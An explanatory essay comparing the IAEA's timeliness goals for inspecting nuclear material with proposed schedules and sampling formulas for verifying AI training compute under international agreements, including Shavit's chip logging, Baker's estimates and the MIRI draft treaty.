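# The IAEA timeliness goal as a model for how often to verify AI compute

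## How the IAEA decides how often to inspect nuclear material

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that states which have promised not to build nuclear weapons keep their uranium and plutonium in peaceful use. Its inspectors cannot watch all of this material continuously, so the agency sets a target for how often to inspect each category of material, called the timeliness goal. The faster a state could turn a material into the metal parts of a bomb, the more often inspectors check it. People who draft treaties on artificial intelligence face a similar problem with the chips that train AI models, and the timeliness goal is the obvious precedent.

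The IAEA calls its checking measures safeguards. Under the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), in force since 1970, every member except China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States accepts safeguards on all its peaceful nuclear material. The individual agreements follow a 1972 template, INFCIRC/153, whose paragraph 28 gives the aim as "timely detection of diversion of significant quantities of nuclear material". Diversion is the secret removal of declared material from peaceful use. Removal "for purposes unknown" also counts, so the agency need not prove that anyone is building a bomb. The same paragraph gives a second aim, which is to deter diversion by the risk of early discovery.

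### Putting numbers on "timely"

The template left both "timely" and "significant" undefined. Cochran (2005), in *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection*, describes how a panel of technical experts, the Standing Advisory Group on Safeguards Implementation (SAGSI), worked for several years to define them. SAGSI decided that four quantities needed a figure: the amount of material that counts as significant, the time within which a loss must be detected, the probability that inspectors detect it, and the probability that they raise a false alarm. In 1977 it sent its estimates to the IAEA's director of safeguards as provisional guidelines for planning and judging inspections, explicitly not as requirements, and the agency accepted them on those terms. They were later included in the IAEA's *Safeguards Glossary*, which has no legal force.

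The current edition of that glossary (IAEA, 2022) defines a significant quantity as the approximate amount of nuclear material with which the possibility of making one nuclear explosive cannot be ruled out. The amount is 8 kilograms for plutonium, 25 kilograms of the fissile isotope uranium-235 for highly enriched uranium (at least 20% uranium-235), and 75 kilograms of uranium-235 for less enriched uranium. These amounts allow for manufacturing losses, so they are not critical masses.

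Conversion time is the time needed to turn a given form of nuclear material into the metal components of a weapon. It does not include the time needed to move the material to a secret facility or to assemble the weapon.

In the 2001 edition, the IAEA defined detection time as the longest time that may pass between a diversion and its discovery, and said it should roughly match the conversion time. The 2022 edition defines it more loosely, as an estimate of the time available for detecting a step on the way to a weapon. The older definition is the useful one for setting a schedule, because it limits how long inspectors may take to discover a diversion. The timeliness goal is the target detection time for a category of material. The timeliness goals below come from the 2001 edition, and the conversion times are the same in both editions.

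| Material | Conversion time | Timeliness goal |
|---|---|---|
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium as metal | 7–10 days | One month |
| Unirradiated compounds of the same, such as oxides and mixed fuel, and scrap | 1–3 weeks | One month |
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium in irradiated fuel | 1–3 months | Three months |
| Uranium enriched below 20%, natural and depleted uranium, thorium | 3–12 months | One year |

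For metal, the goal is about three times the longest conversion time. In the second row it is a little longer than the longest conversion time, and in the last two rows the two are equal.

The conversion times are based on pessimistic assumptions. The IAEA supposes that the state already has every plant it needs, that its engineers have rehearsed the process (for instance by machining dummy parts from a substitute metal), and that they have built, assembled and tested all the non-nuclear parts of the bomb, so that only the fissile material is missing. Few states that might consider diversion would be so well prepared, but the agency's standard inspection rules, the Safeguards Criteria, start from the premise that this cannot be ruled out, whatever else is known about the state. This has a diplomatic advantage, because inspectors can justify a monthly visit by the material in the store, without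 accusing or judging the government that owns it.

### One month with eight kilograms of plutonium

Suppose a state keeps plutonium metal in a declared store, and inspectors finish a check on day 0. On day 1 the state removes 8 kilograms, one significant quantity, and leaves dummy pieces behind, which the IAEA lists among the concealment methods it expects. Making the metal into weapon parts takes seven to ten days, so if transport takes no time, the parts are ready between day 8 and day 11. If the inspectors notice the dummies when they return on day 30, the detection time is 29 days. That meets the timeliness goal, but the parts have been ready for about three weeks.

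The IAEA's 2001 definition of conversion time assumes that a state plans its operation to minimize the risk of discovery. Such a state would remove the plutonium the day after a visit, so inspectors would have to come about once a week to be confident of finding the removal before the parts were finished. If the state picked a day at random instead, monthly inspections would reveal the missing plutonium in time only if the removal fell in the last seven to ten days before a visit, which is between a quarter and a third of the month.

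An inspection can also miss a removal. Inspectors measure samples, and in 2001 the agency planned its accounting checks for a detection probability of 90% where it wanted a high one and 20% where a low one was enough. The monthly goal therefore gives the agency a fair chance of learning about a removal within weeks, but it cannot stop a prepared state from finishing the parts. The agency relies on the risk of detection to deter states from trying, though it calls the level of deterrence "essentially non-quantifiable".

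The timeliness goal covers only what the agency calls abrupt diversion, in which a full significant quantity leaves more or less at once. A state could also take a few grams at a time, and inspectors rely on the material balance to detect this. The operator periodically takes a full physical inventory, and the agency checks it against what went in and out since the last one. More frequent visits do little to catch such gradual diversion, because each removal is too small to distinguish from measurement error.

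INFCIRC/153 also requires the agency to keep routine inspections to the minimum number that is still effective, and to avoid undue interference in the running of plants. A site that neither holds nor handles more than five kilograms of plutonium a year gets at most one routine inspection annually, which makes sense because five kilograms is less than one significant quantity (eight kilograms).

### Seals, cameras and trusted states

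Inspectors can do much of the monthly work without measuring the material again. Once they have verified a container, they can seal it and point a camera at it. If the seal is intact at the next visit and the recording shows nothing unusual, the earlier measurement still holds. The agency calls this continuity of knowledge. Inspectors have to examine a simple metal seal to learn whether it has been broken, so it reduces the measuring done at each visit but does not let them detect a breach any sooner. An electronic seal logs every opening and, where the state agrees, can send its data to Vienna, so the agency may learn of a breach between visits. According to the IAEA, this remote transmission reduces the inspection effort needed. Because a broken seal does not show that material is missing, the agency measures the material again to find out.

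The agency can also relax the timeliness goals themselves. After inspectors found undeclared nuclear work in the early 1990s, most famously in Iraq, the IAEA drew up the Additional Protocol of 1997, under which a state gives it more information and wider access. If a state has this protocol in force, and the agency finds no sign of diversion, misuse of declared plants, or undeclared material or activities anywhere in the country, it can draw the "broader conclusion" that all nuclear material there remains in peaceful use. It first did so in 1999. Once the agency has drawn this conclusion for a state, it may apply integrated safeguards, a combination of measures that lets it do less at some facilities and allows longer timeliness goals.

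An interval on the order of a month is right for plutonium in the worst case, where the state already has a hidden workshop ready to make it into a weapon. If the agency has good grounds to think that no such workshop exists, the state would have to build one first, which would add to the time it needs to make a weapon. Wide access across the country can give the agency those grounds and so let it visit the store less often. The reliability of the longer interval then depends on how well the agency can search for hidden plants.

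Since 2014 the IAEA has based each new state-level inspection plan on an analysis of the routes that state could take to acquire weapon material. The standard criteria remain the main basis for inspections in states without such a plan.

### Cochran's objection

Thomas Cochran of the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, argued against the goals at a London conference in 2005. He accepted the conversion time of seven to ten days for metal. By his reconstruction, Los Alamos made the last uranium parts of the Hiroshima bomb in nine days or less in 1945, so that range seemed reasonable for a modern state. But he was puzzled that the goal allowed a month to pass when the parts could be made in ten days at most.

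He then argued that even the shorter figure would not help stop anyone. Ten or even thirty days would not be enough for IAEA staff to write a report for the agency's Board of Governors and for the Board to take it to the United Nations Security Council, let alone for diplomatic pressure to change a government's mind. This objection differs from the first, because weekly inspections would fix the mismatch between the goal and the conversion time but would still leave diplomats the same few days to respond.

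Cochran also doubted the numbers further down the table. A pilot plant that extracts plutonium from 80 tonnes of spent fuel a year handles roughly 800 kilograms of plutonium, and its records typically fail to balance by 0.5 to 1% of that, or 4 to 8 kilograms. Ordinary measurement error could therefore hide the loss of up to a full significant quantity in a year. At a commercial plant ten times the size, it could hide the same amount in about a month. Cochran thought the allowance of one to three months for irradiated fuel was meaningless for a state with such a plant, since the state could divert plutonium that the plant had already separated.

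Low-enriched uranium had a similar weakness. Centrifuge plants are small and easy to hide, and a state that starts from reactor fuel instead of natural uranium can save more than 80% of the enrichment work. He estimated that conversion would then take weeks to months. He also argued that the significant quantities for plutonium and highly enriched uranium were about eight times too large.

The agency also inspected less often than its goals implied, which Cochran attributed to limited money and resistance from member states. He proposed setting each goal at the short end of the conversion time range. He thought even this would often give no useful warning, so he also proposed barring states without nuclear weapons from having the most dangerous materials and plants.

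The timeliness figures from SAGSI, the IAEA's safeguards advisory group, were planning guidelines from the start, and INFCIRC/153 requires the agency to weigh detection against the burden on operators. In *The Role of Timeliness in IAEA Safeguards* (1989), Jennekens, who worked at the IAEA, and Lovett described a wide range of views within the profession on whether to spend effort on faster detection or on more sensitive detection. They also noted that many member states had come to care more about assurance that nothing was missing than about deterring diversion through early discovery. A state that mainly wants assurance can accept a month's delay if the result is reliable.

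The ten-day figure assumes the worst case, and a real state would probably need longer because something in its preparations would be missing or would go wrong. This makes the monthly goal easier to defend in practice, but the reasoning behind it is still inconsistent. If the worst case is the right basis for planning, the goal for metal is too long, and if it is too pessimistic, the agency should say what it thinks the realistic time is. Cochran seems right about this. The IAEA's 2022 glossary still uses the conversion times and significant quantities he criticised.

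### Iran since June 2025

The one-month goal is now hardest to meet in Iran. Iran stopped applying the Additional Protocol in February 2021, so it does not qualify for relaxed goals, and it is the only NPT member without nuclear weapons to have produced highly enriched uranium. Israel began attacking Iran's nuclear sites on 13 June 2025, and the United States later joined. The IAEA stopped all inspections in Iran the day the attacks began, and by the end of the month it had decided to withdraw its inspectors for their safety. On 2 July Iran enacted a law suspending cooperation with the IAEA.

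On 30 July, 47 days after the first strikes, the IAEA reminded Iran by letter that the standard timeliness goal for one significant quantity of highly enriched uranium was one month, and that verification was therefore overdue. In its 3 September report to the Board, *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025), the agency cited the letter and added that it could give no "conclusion or assurance regarding Iran's nuclear programme" unless Iran allowed full safeguards to resume.

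In its next quarterly report, also titled *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025) and dated 12 November, the IAEA estimated that Iran had 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched up to 60% on 13 June, of which inspectors had verified 432.9 kilograms. At 60%, the total contains about 265 kilograms of uranium-235, or about ten and a half significant quantities. The material was uranium hexafluoride, a compound, for which the table gives a conversion time of one to three weeks. After five months without access, the agency called verification "long overdue" and said it had lost continuity of knowledge of the material at the bombed sites.

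According to a confidential IAEA report of 13 November 2026, described in the Associated Press' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed while it is under threat* (2026), the agency had still been unable to verify the stockpile 17 months after the attacks began. That delay is roughly 25 times the longest conversion time in the IAEA's table for this kind of material. On 19 November the United States, Britain, France and Germany again pressed Iran to let inspectors into the bombed sites, accusing it of "stonewalling", according to Murphy's *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites* (2026).

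Iran says it cannot discuss monitoring while the American president threatens further attacks, but that it will resume its safeguards obligations when conditions allow. The threat is real, since the United States and Israel struck Iran again in February 2026.

Inspectors kept returning to the Bushehr power reactor, most recently in September 2026. The IAEA also lists inspections at four other undamaged facilities, in Tehran, during the autumn of 2025, although the Associated Press calls Bushehr the only facility inspected since June 2025. The agency also studies satellite images. It can still say, to within a few kilograms, how much enriched uranium there was on the day the attacks began, but it cannot confirm that the material is still where it was. It has not said that Iran diverted it. The 17 months also do not prove that Iran has weapon parts, because the conversion time assumes working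 secret plants, and the strikes hit Iran's declared conversion plant at Isfahan, among other sites.

A second gap lies outside the timeliness rule, because no inspection interval helps if inspectors cannot find the site. On 12 June 2025 Iran declared a new enrichment plant at Isfahan. Inspectors were to visit on the 13th, the day the bombing began. According to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026), the agency still does not know exactly where the plant is or whether it contains nuclear material.

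Because the IAEA had fixed the interval decades earlier, it could declare verification in Iran overdue within weeks, without having to show that Iran had done anything with the nuclear material. But a timeliness goal only sets the date by which inspectors should have checked. Whether they get access depends on the state and on the governments that put pressure on it.

### The corresponding quantities for AI

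An agreement on AI could count training compute where the IAEA counts kilograms of nuclear material. Developers produce a model in a training run, in which large numbers of specialised processors, or AI chips, adjust the model's internal numbers until it performs well on its training data. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations in the run and the usual measure of its size. It is given in FLOP (floating-point operations), so a run of 10^25 FLOP takes ten trillion trillion operations. Because chips differ in speed, analysts often express a stock of them in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would have the same computing speed. A compute threshold is the amount of training compute above which an agreement forbids or regulates a run, and it plays roughly the same role as the significant quantity in the nuclear rule. The time a violator would need to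 cross the threshold depends on how many chips it has and how fast they are, and is the closest equivalent in AI to conversion time.

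## The first schedules for sampling AI chips

The idea of inspecting AI chips on a schedule goes back to two 2023 papers, written in parallel, that cite each other. In *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, Baker (2023) asked what an AI treaty could borrow from nuclear inspections. Baker explains that the IAEA aims to inspect often enough to find a diversion of nuclear material before the state can finish a weapon, but does not apply this reasoning to chips. In Baker's cost estimate, the frequency of chip inspections is a number to fill in.

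Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, worked out what the inspectors would look for on a chip and how many chips they would need to examine. (Chinchilla is a language model from the AI company DeepMind.)

### What the inspectors would look for

Harmless and forbidden models can be trained on the same hardware, so looking at a data centre reveals little about which kind it is training. Shavit proposes making each chip keep a record. During training, a chip holds part of the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts. The chip's built-in software would copy these weights at random moments and compute a hash, a short fingerprint that in practice no other set of weights would produce. The timing must be random because an owner who knew it could swap in a harmless model's weights just beforehand.

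An inspector who finds a hash asks the owner for the history of the run behind it, including the code and data. A computer cluster that both sides trust then repeats short stretches of the training and checks whether the results match the recorded weights. The inspector never needs to see the model itself. Shavit presents the scheme as a design with open problems, including how to recognise a forged history reliably.

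Inspectors would have to examine chips physically, although it would be ideal for the chips to send in their own records. A government that owns a chip can take it apart, and hardware specialists assume that such an owner can defeat its security. Most such attacks leave physical damage, so inspectors would pick chips at random from a register, check their serial numbers, read their logs and look for tampering. Finding a snapshot from a forbidden run on one chip would be enough to expose the run. Inspectors could examine the chips at the data centre or have them sent to a neutral site.

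### How many chips to examine

Shavit's Equation 1 gives the number of chips, s, that inspectors must examine in each monitoring period:

s ≥ log(1 − p) / log(1 − (H / aTC) · (1 − e^(−f·T_m))) · (T_m / T)

| Symbol | Meaning | Value in the example |
|---|---|---|
| H | Compute threshold | 9.9 × 10^24 FLOP |
| a | Operations per chip per day | 8.64 × 10^19 (one H100) |
| T | Days the violator takes to perform H operations | 365 |
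| C | Chips the owner has | 100,000 |
| f | Snapshots per chip per day | 0.1 |
| T_m | Days in a monitoring period | 30 |
| p | Desired probability of detection | 90% |

The example, taken from Shavit, is a projected larger version of Chinchilla that would take about 10^25 FLOP to train. Training it in a year would require H/aT chips, or 314 H100s running at full speed. Dividing by C gives a 0.31% chance that a randomly chosen chip took part.

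The chip must also have saved a snapshot. If chips save one every ten days on average, the chance that a chip saved none in 30 days is e^(−3), or about 5%, so about 95% of the chips involved in the run will hold at least one. Multiplying this 95% by the chance that a chip was involved gives a 0.30% probability that examining a single chip exposes the run.

The ratio of logarithms then gives the number of chips, here 771, that inspectors must examine to reduce the chance of missing every time to 10%. The last factor, T_m/T, spreads these over the length of the run, at about 64 chips every 30 days. Inspectors would therefore examine fewer than 1% of the owner's chips in a year.

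The 90% confidence applies only to runs of at least twice the threshold, H. Snapshots from the first H operations don't prove that a run exceeded the threshold, because the owner might have stopped there, so the formula covers the next H operations. To catch a run of just 10^25 FLOP with the same confidence, inspectors would have to halve H, which would double the sample to about 1,540 chips a year. Shavit suggests that missing a run below twice the threshold may matter little, because models improve slowly with extra compute.

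An owner might also try to hide a training run by using fewer chips for longer. Inspectors are then less likely to sample one of those chips in any given round, but they get more rounds. Shavit calculates that this lowers the chance of detection by less than 5%, even if the run takes a hundred times as long.

### Why checking more often costs little extra

If inspectors came every 7 days, the formula would require about 1,460 chips a year, nearly twice as many. The whole increase comes from the lower chance that a chip has saved a snapshot between inspections. Chips save one every ten days on average, so after a week about half of those involved in the run would have none.

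This estimate is too pessimistic for a run that lasts a year, because the formula applies the first week's 50% to every later week. The logs stay on the chip, so after a month of training nearly every chip used holds a snapshot. The penalty does apply to a run that takes only about a week. Weekly inspections would need only about 730 chips a year if the owner had to log more often, at one snapshot a day. But Shavit wants to keep snapshots rare, since each one briefly freezes a chip and may delay all the others on the same run.

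Apart from the snapshots, the number of chips inspectors need to examine each year hardly depends on the interval between visits. The same 10^25 FLOP that takes 314 H100s a year takes about 3,800 H100s to finish in 30 days and about 16,400 to finish in a week. A violator that wants to finish sooner has to use a larger share of its chips, so each randomly chosen chip is more likely to be one of them. Inspectors who visit four times as often can therefore examine about a quarter as many chips on each visit.

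Nuclear inspectors have no such advantage, because a state that converts its plutonium faster does not need to steal more of it. The advantage reduces the number of chips inspectors must sample, but weekly inspections would still mean more travel and more interruptions than monthly ones, unless owners sent their chips to a central site.

Baker's formula for the number of chips to examine each year is simpler:

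F · log(1 − p) / log(1 − M/N)

F is the number of checks per year, M is the number of chips needed for a serious violation, and N is the number of chips in the pool. Baker assumes that a violation takes 10,000 to 100,000 chips for a year, that the pool holds 2.5 billion chips, and that inspectors want a 90% chance of detection. Under these assumptions, inspectors would need to sample 58,000 to 580,000 chips a year. Baker does not state F next to this result, but only F = 1 reproduces it, so the estimate assumes yearly checks.

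If M stays fixed, because the treaty must catch the same number of misused chips however long they have been running, monthly checks would multiply the result by twelve, to between 0.7 and 7 million chips. But a violator who had to finish within a month, between inspections, would need twelve times as many chips, and the total would barely change. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) uses the less favourable rule of thumb that making verification several times as timely multiplies its cost by about the same factor.

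### How many inspectors

Several companies could each contribute a few chips to one forbidden training run, especially if their government told them to. Shavit therefore treats all the world's chips as a single pool. For a pool of 10 million chips, each three times as fast as an H100, inspectors would have to examine about 232,000 a year to catch a run of 10^25 FLOP. At 1,000 chips per inspector per year, that would take 232 inspectors, compared with the 280 the IAEA had in 2021.

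The world's stock has since grown to 20.2 million frontier AI chips, according to a count by the research group Epoch AI cited in *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026). If each counts as one H100, the pool has two thirds of the computing power that Shavit assumed, and about 156 inspectors would be enough. If the chips are as fast as those Shavit assumed, about 470 would be needed. Either way, the staff would be of the same order of magnitude as the IAEA's.

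The number of inspectors also falls as the threshold rises. For a run of 1.27 × 10^26 FLOP, Shavit's original pool would need only about 18. The difference in thresholds explains most of the gap between the two papers. Under Baker's assumptions, inspectors would sample only about 460 to 4,700 chips a year from a pool of 20.2 million, because the violation Baker considers is at least thirty times larger than a run of 10^25 FLOP on H100s.

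Baker compared these costs with the IAEA's. The agency checks about 25,000 seals a year, and Baker estimates that it examines another 140,000 items. Even the high figure for chips is less than four times that workload. Baker assumed that examining one chip would put a hundred out of use for a day. Even if AI chips made up the entire world economy, these interruptions would cost 0.006% of world output, compared with 0.002% for nuclear inspections. Baker calls these calculations extremely rough.

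All these figures assume that inspectors can sample from a complete register of chips. Epoch AI could trace 15.7 million of the 20.2 million chips to the company that owns them, but it has matched only 15% of the total to specific facilities. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that hundreds of thousands to millions of chips have no known owner. Fewer than 4,000 H100s could complete a run of 10^25 FLOP in a month, so a small fraction of these missing chips would be enough for a violation that sampling from the register could not detect. Many older chips also lack the security features that Shavit's logging requires.

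### When the 30 days begin

The IAEA's month starts when the material disappears, before the state has made any weapon parts from it, whereas Shavit's 30 days start when the training run ends and the model already exists. Shavit notes that the model's owner can copy the weights undetectably and run them on consumer hardware. Inspectors who meet the deadline would therefore be too late to prevent the training or the copying. Detection can also take one monitoring period longer than 30 days if the run does not line up with the periods.

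Some inspections will take place during the training run. But the formula counts only evidence from after the run crosses the threshold, so even if one of these inspections catches the run, the owner already has a model trained up to the forbidden size.

The threat of discovery can deter violations even if discovery comes late. Shavit assumes that a chip owner will break the rule only if it can keep appearing to comply, so a 90% chance of exposure a month afterwards is a serious threat. The IAEA relies on deterrence in a similar way. Shavit's assumption seems reasonable for a company that faces prosecution, but it is much less safe for a government that expects the finished model to be worth the penalty.

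Shavit briefly suggests a way to stop a run before it reaches the threshold, H. Inspectors can set their target at a fraction of H and sample chips on a rolling basis. For example, suppose the treaty forbids runs of 10^25 FLOP and inspectors target a tenth of that. A run that would reach 10^25 FLOP in 100 days passes twice the lower target on day 20, and monthly sampling would probably expose it by day 50, when it is half finished.

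The lower target requires a sample ten times as large, about 7,700 chips a year for the owner in the example. The inspectors would also find many lawful runs that had passed the lower target but would stop before the real threshold, so they would need to know in advance how large each run was going to be.

Even the lower target does not help against a fast enough run. If the violator finishes in 30 days, it passes twice the lower target on day 6, and the same monthly sampling might not expose it until day 36. To be sure of catching it in time, the inspectors would need a sampling interval shorter than the time left in the run. The IAEA's timeliness goal follows the same reasoning, with conversion time in place of the length of a training run. Shavit cites the IAEA as a precedent and for the size of its staff but does not apply this reasoning, and the 30 days are an assumption.

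### Who uses the IAEA's timing rule

Later writers often mention the IAEA. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) calls its safeguards the most frequently cited model for governing AI internationally, and *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) calls the agency a "widely invoked reference point". These writers usually discuss the agency's institutions and inspection methods, and say much less about how it decides when to inspect.

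*Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* (Krawec, 2026) is the most systematic comparison. Krawec goes through 24 of the agency's tools and looks for an AI counterpart to each, but doesn't discuss the timeliness goal or derive an interval for inspecting chips. The paper touches on frequency only when discussing voluntary reporting. States with an Additional Protocol must make formal reports once a year, but some volunteer information every quarter or every month, which lets the agency follow up sooner. Krawec proposes a similar voluntary scheme for AI developers.

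*The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) comes closer to the timing rule. It covers models whose weights anyone can download, and argues for controls built into chips instead of limits on access to models. Gomes explains that the IAEA sets the frequency of routine inspections by the type of facility, the amount of material it holds and the amount that passes through it, but doesn't mention conversion time. For AI, Gomes proposes compliance reviews "at defined intervals" without saying how long the intervals should be.

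Gomes adds an automatic penalty for delay, which the nuclear system lacks. Chips would have to report their status regularly, and a chip that missed its date would lose some of its capabilities until it complied. The IAEA could tell Iran that verification was overdue, but it had no way to penalize the delay itself. A chip with an expiring licence would slow down whether or not governments agreed on a response, unless its owner had disabled the mechanism.

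Another approach relies less on a fixed schedule. Uppsala University (2026) proposes a network that would monitor power grids, chip exports and cloud services, with on-site inspections as a second layer. Inspectors would routinely visit the most important sites, but an anomaly in the data could also trigger an inspection automatically, without any state having to accuse another. According to the proposal, inspection protocols would need constant revision because AI capabilities change on cycles of 6 to 24 months.

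*Summary* (2026), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), still lists Shavit's logs as an option, alongside re-running workloads and measuring power use. But other proposals would keep inspectors or instruments at the data centre all the time. In the regime that Koopmanschap and Barten consider sufficient for declared sites, inspectors at first have continuous access to the chips, while cameras and sensors monitor what the chips are doing. If that works, the time between visits matters much less at those sites, and the remaining delay is how long someone takes to notice an alarm and act on it.

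## How long a forbidden training run takes, and what draft agreements require

An alarm at a data centre is useful only if the forbidden training run is still going when someone responds. The length of the run, which takes the place of conversion time, follows from a simple division:

training time = compute threshold / (number of chips × peak speed per chip × share of that speed achieved)

Chips never reach their peak speed in training, because they spend part of the time waiting for data from memory and from each other. It is reasonable to assume they average 40% of peak. *Article II*, the definitions article in an online version of MIRI's draft treaty, puts the peak speed of an H100 at 990 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers. At 40% of that speed, one H100 would need about 80 years to perform 10^24 operations, the threshold above which MIRI would ban training. Using more chips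 shortens the time in proportion.

| H100s | Time to 10^24 FLOP (16-bit, 40% of peak) | Time to 10^24 FLOP (8-bit, 50% of peak) |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 5 years | 2 years |
| 1,000 | 29 days | 12 days |
| 10,000 | 2.9 days | 28 hours |
| 100,000 | 7 hours | 2.8 hours |

The last column uses MIRI's assumptions, which its researchers call "realistic but optimistic". An H100 handles 8-bit numbers twice as fast as 16-bit ones, and the draft counts each 8-bit operation in full, so a developer who trains with 8-bit numbers reaches the threshold sooner. The times for the largest clusters are probably too short, since chips in a bigger cluster tend to spend more time waiting for each other.

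If detection time should roughly match the length of the run, as in the IAEA's older definition, a threshold of 10^24 FLOP would allow monthly visits at a site with up to about 970 H100s and weekly visits at one with up to about 4,200 (at 40% of peak). At a site with 100,000, inspectors would have to come every seven hours, and a run that began just after one visit would still be finishing as they arrived for the next. Visits at intervals therefore cannot be timely at a large data centre, and inspectors might as well be stationed there.

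A forbidden run would take longer to carry out if the threshold were much higher. Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight proposals and found two that ban training only above 10^27 FLOP: *A Narrow Path*, by Andrea Miotti and co-authors, and *Keep the Future Human*, by Anthony Aguirre. Both also cap the speed of a cluster, Aguirre's at 10^20 operations a second (roughly 100,000 H100s) and Miotti's at a tenth of that. Running at 40% of its peak, a cluster at Aguirre's cap would need about 290 days to reach the threshold, and one at Miotti's cap would need nearly eight years. Monthly visits could catch such a run in time if the chips kept a reliable record of it. But developers could lawfully use a thousand times as much training compute as MIRI would allow.

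### The MIRI draft agreement

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) is the most detailed draft. Under it, the United States and China would lead a coalition to stop anyone from building superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. The agreement would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP. This limit is strict, because the Chinese company DeepSeek used about three times as much compute to train its V3 model, which was near the state of the art in August 2025.

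Training runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP would need approval in advance. The developer would have to show inspectors the code and data and estimate the total compute. American and Chinese inspectors at the site would each have to approve the run in writing. Anyone could train below 10^22 FLOP without approval.

Advance approval deals with a problem in Shavit's sampling schedule, where inspectors looking for runs below the real threshold could not tell which ones would go on to cross it. Under the MIRI draft, an undeclared run of 10^24 FLOP becomes a violation when it passes 10^22 FLOP, at 1% complete. That takes seven hours on 1,000 chips, with almost 29 days to go, and four minutes on 100,000 chips, with seven hours to go.

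Scher and colleagues would require any cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, to be in a declared and monitored facility. Smaller clusters could stay where they are without monitoring. This limit lengthens breakout time. Someone with 16 H100s would need two to five years to reach 10^24 FLOP, which gives a whistleblower or a police investigation a fair chance of exposing the run first. The threshold is a compromise, because very few individuals own that many chips but authorities would struggle to find much smaller clusters.

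An owner could try to link several small clusters, and 63 of them would bring the training time back to about a month. The draft therefore counts chips that work together over a network as one cluster, however far apart they are. It also restricts research into methods for spreading a training run across unmonitored sites. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, startups have already trained models with up to 10 billion weights over ordinary internet connections, so this restriction would come late.

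At large declared sites the breakout time is only hours or days, so the draft's requirements are meant to shorten detection time instead. Members must accept continuous verification, which can include resident inspectors, tamper-proof cameras, measurements of power and network traffic, devices on the chips, and re-running declared work. If these methods cannot establish what the chips are doing, the operator must switch the chips off, and inspectors or instruments must continually confirm that they stay off. A switched-off chip is a little like a sealed container of plutonium, because the inspector only has to check that nothing has happened to it.

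Scher and colleagues compare this monitoring with IAEA safeguards and cite the agency's 1,400 cameras and 23,000 seals as precedent. They justify continuous verification by arguing that chip owners could probably bypass today's remote monitoring, and do not appeal to the IAEA's timing rule. The training times are a separate reason for continuous verification, and would still apply if every chip kept a perfect log.

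The draft still sets fixed deadlines for other tasks. Members must update their register of chips at least every 90 days and announce transfers 14 days ahead. If the coalition's Executive Council calls for an inspection of a suspected secret site, the host state must give access within 24 hours. That is soon enough to reach a hidden cluster of 1,000 chips before it finishes a forbidden run, and perhaps one of 10,000. The larger delay may come before the Council calls for an inspection, because it decides by consensus and its first members are the United States and China, so either could block an inspection on its own territory. An accused state also has five days to explain itself, by which time 10,000 chips could have finished the run. Scher and colleagues accept that this deadline may have to be shorter.

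A state could also violate the agreement openly by expelling the inspectors. The authors concede that verification does not prevent this, and they rely on sanctions and, as a last resort, sabotage or military strikes. A state with 100,000 H100s could pass the 10^24 FLOP threshold on the day the inspectors left. It would not necessarily have a dangerous system by then, because the authors set the threshold below the level at which they expected danger from 2025 algorithms. A run a hundred times larger would take the same chips 29 days. Nobody knows how much compute superintelligence would need, so the number of days of training between the threshold and a dangerous system is also unknown.

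### Breakout time without a data centre

These training times assume that the violator already has working chips, power and code. A state that lacks them would take far longer. The IAEA similarly assumes that a state already has every plant it needs. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025), a catalogue of about 400 research questions, treats compute breakout time as a key issue for any agreement that relies on monitoring chips. Its reasoning resembles the IAEA's, but it does not cite the IAEA's conversion times.

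Some of their questions concern secret chip production. How long would China or North Korea need to make a chip as good as an H100, from different starting points? Could older factories make usable AI chips, and would these perform 1.3 or 5 times worse? How much could a state expand production if it made this a very high priority? Others concern secret data centres, including how quickly a state could build one and how far controls built into the chips would slow it down.

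Barnett and Scher leave these questions open, but the formula suggests which answers matter most. If a state's chips were five times slower, a run on 10,000 of them would take about 15 days instead of three, a small delay compared with the years it could take to set up chip production. Slow chips would hinder a violator more by requiring a larger site, which is harder to hide.

Barnett and Scher also ask how long breakout time needs to be and how governments could lengthen it, for example by dismantling the chip supply chain. Scher and colleagues considered that option for their draft, and estimate that if the world decommissioned its AI chips and the industry that makes them, a state might need a decade or more to rebuild. They decided against it because people would lose the benefits of existing AI, and because they think governments can track chips and verify how owners use them. The milder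 measures in their draft let the Executive Council cap yearly chip production and require a withdrawing state to give 12 months' notice and either hand over its large clusters or disable them permanently.

A secret data centre that already has its chips is the hardest case. Koopmanschap and Barten judge that outside observers could find most sites of 10,000 H100-equivalents or more if nobody tried to hide them, and that smaller sites would be much harder to find. They cannot rule out that a state actively concealing its sites could hide clusters of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents. Clusters of that size could finish a run of 10^24 FLOP in seven hours to three days. Intelligence agencies would therefore need to discover the site while the state was still building it or collecting the chips, which takes much longer than the run.

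### Periodic inspection and continuous monitoring

*Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (Barnett, Scher and Abecassis, 2025) gives its highest readiness rating to both periodic inspections and ongoing monitoring of data centres, meaning that no technological hurdle prevents governments from using them today. It gives its lowest rating to controls built into chips, because no working prototype exists.

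Under the scheme, periodic inspections check that the declared chips are still there. Checking at intervals makes sense because an owner who removes chips has to install them elsewhere before training anything. Ongoing monitoring covers what happens at the site between inspections.

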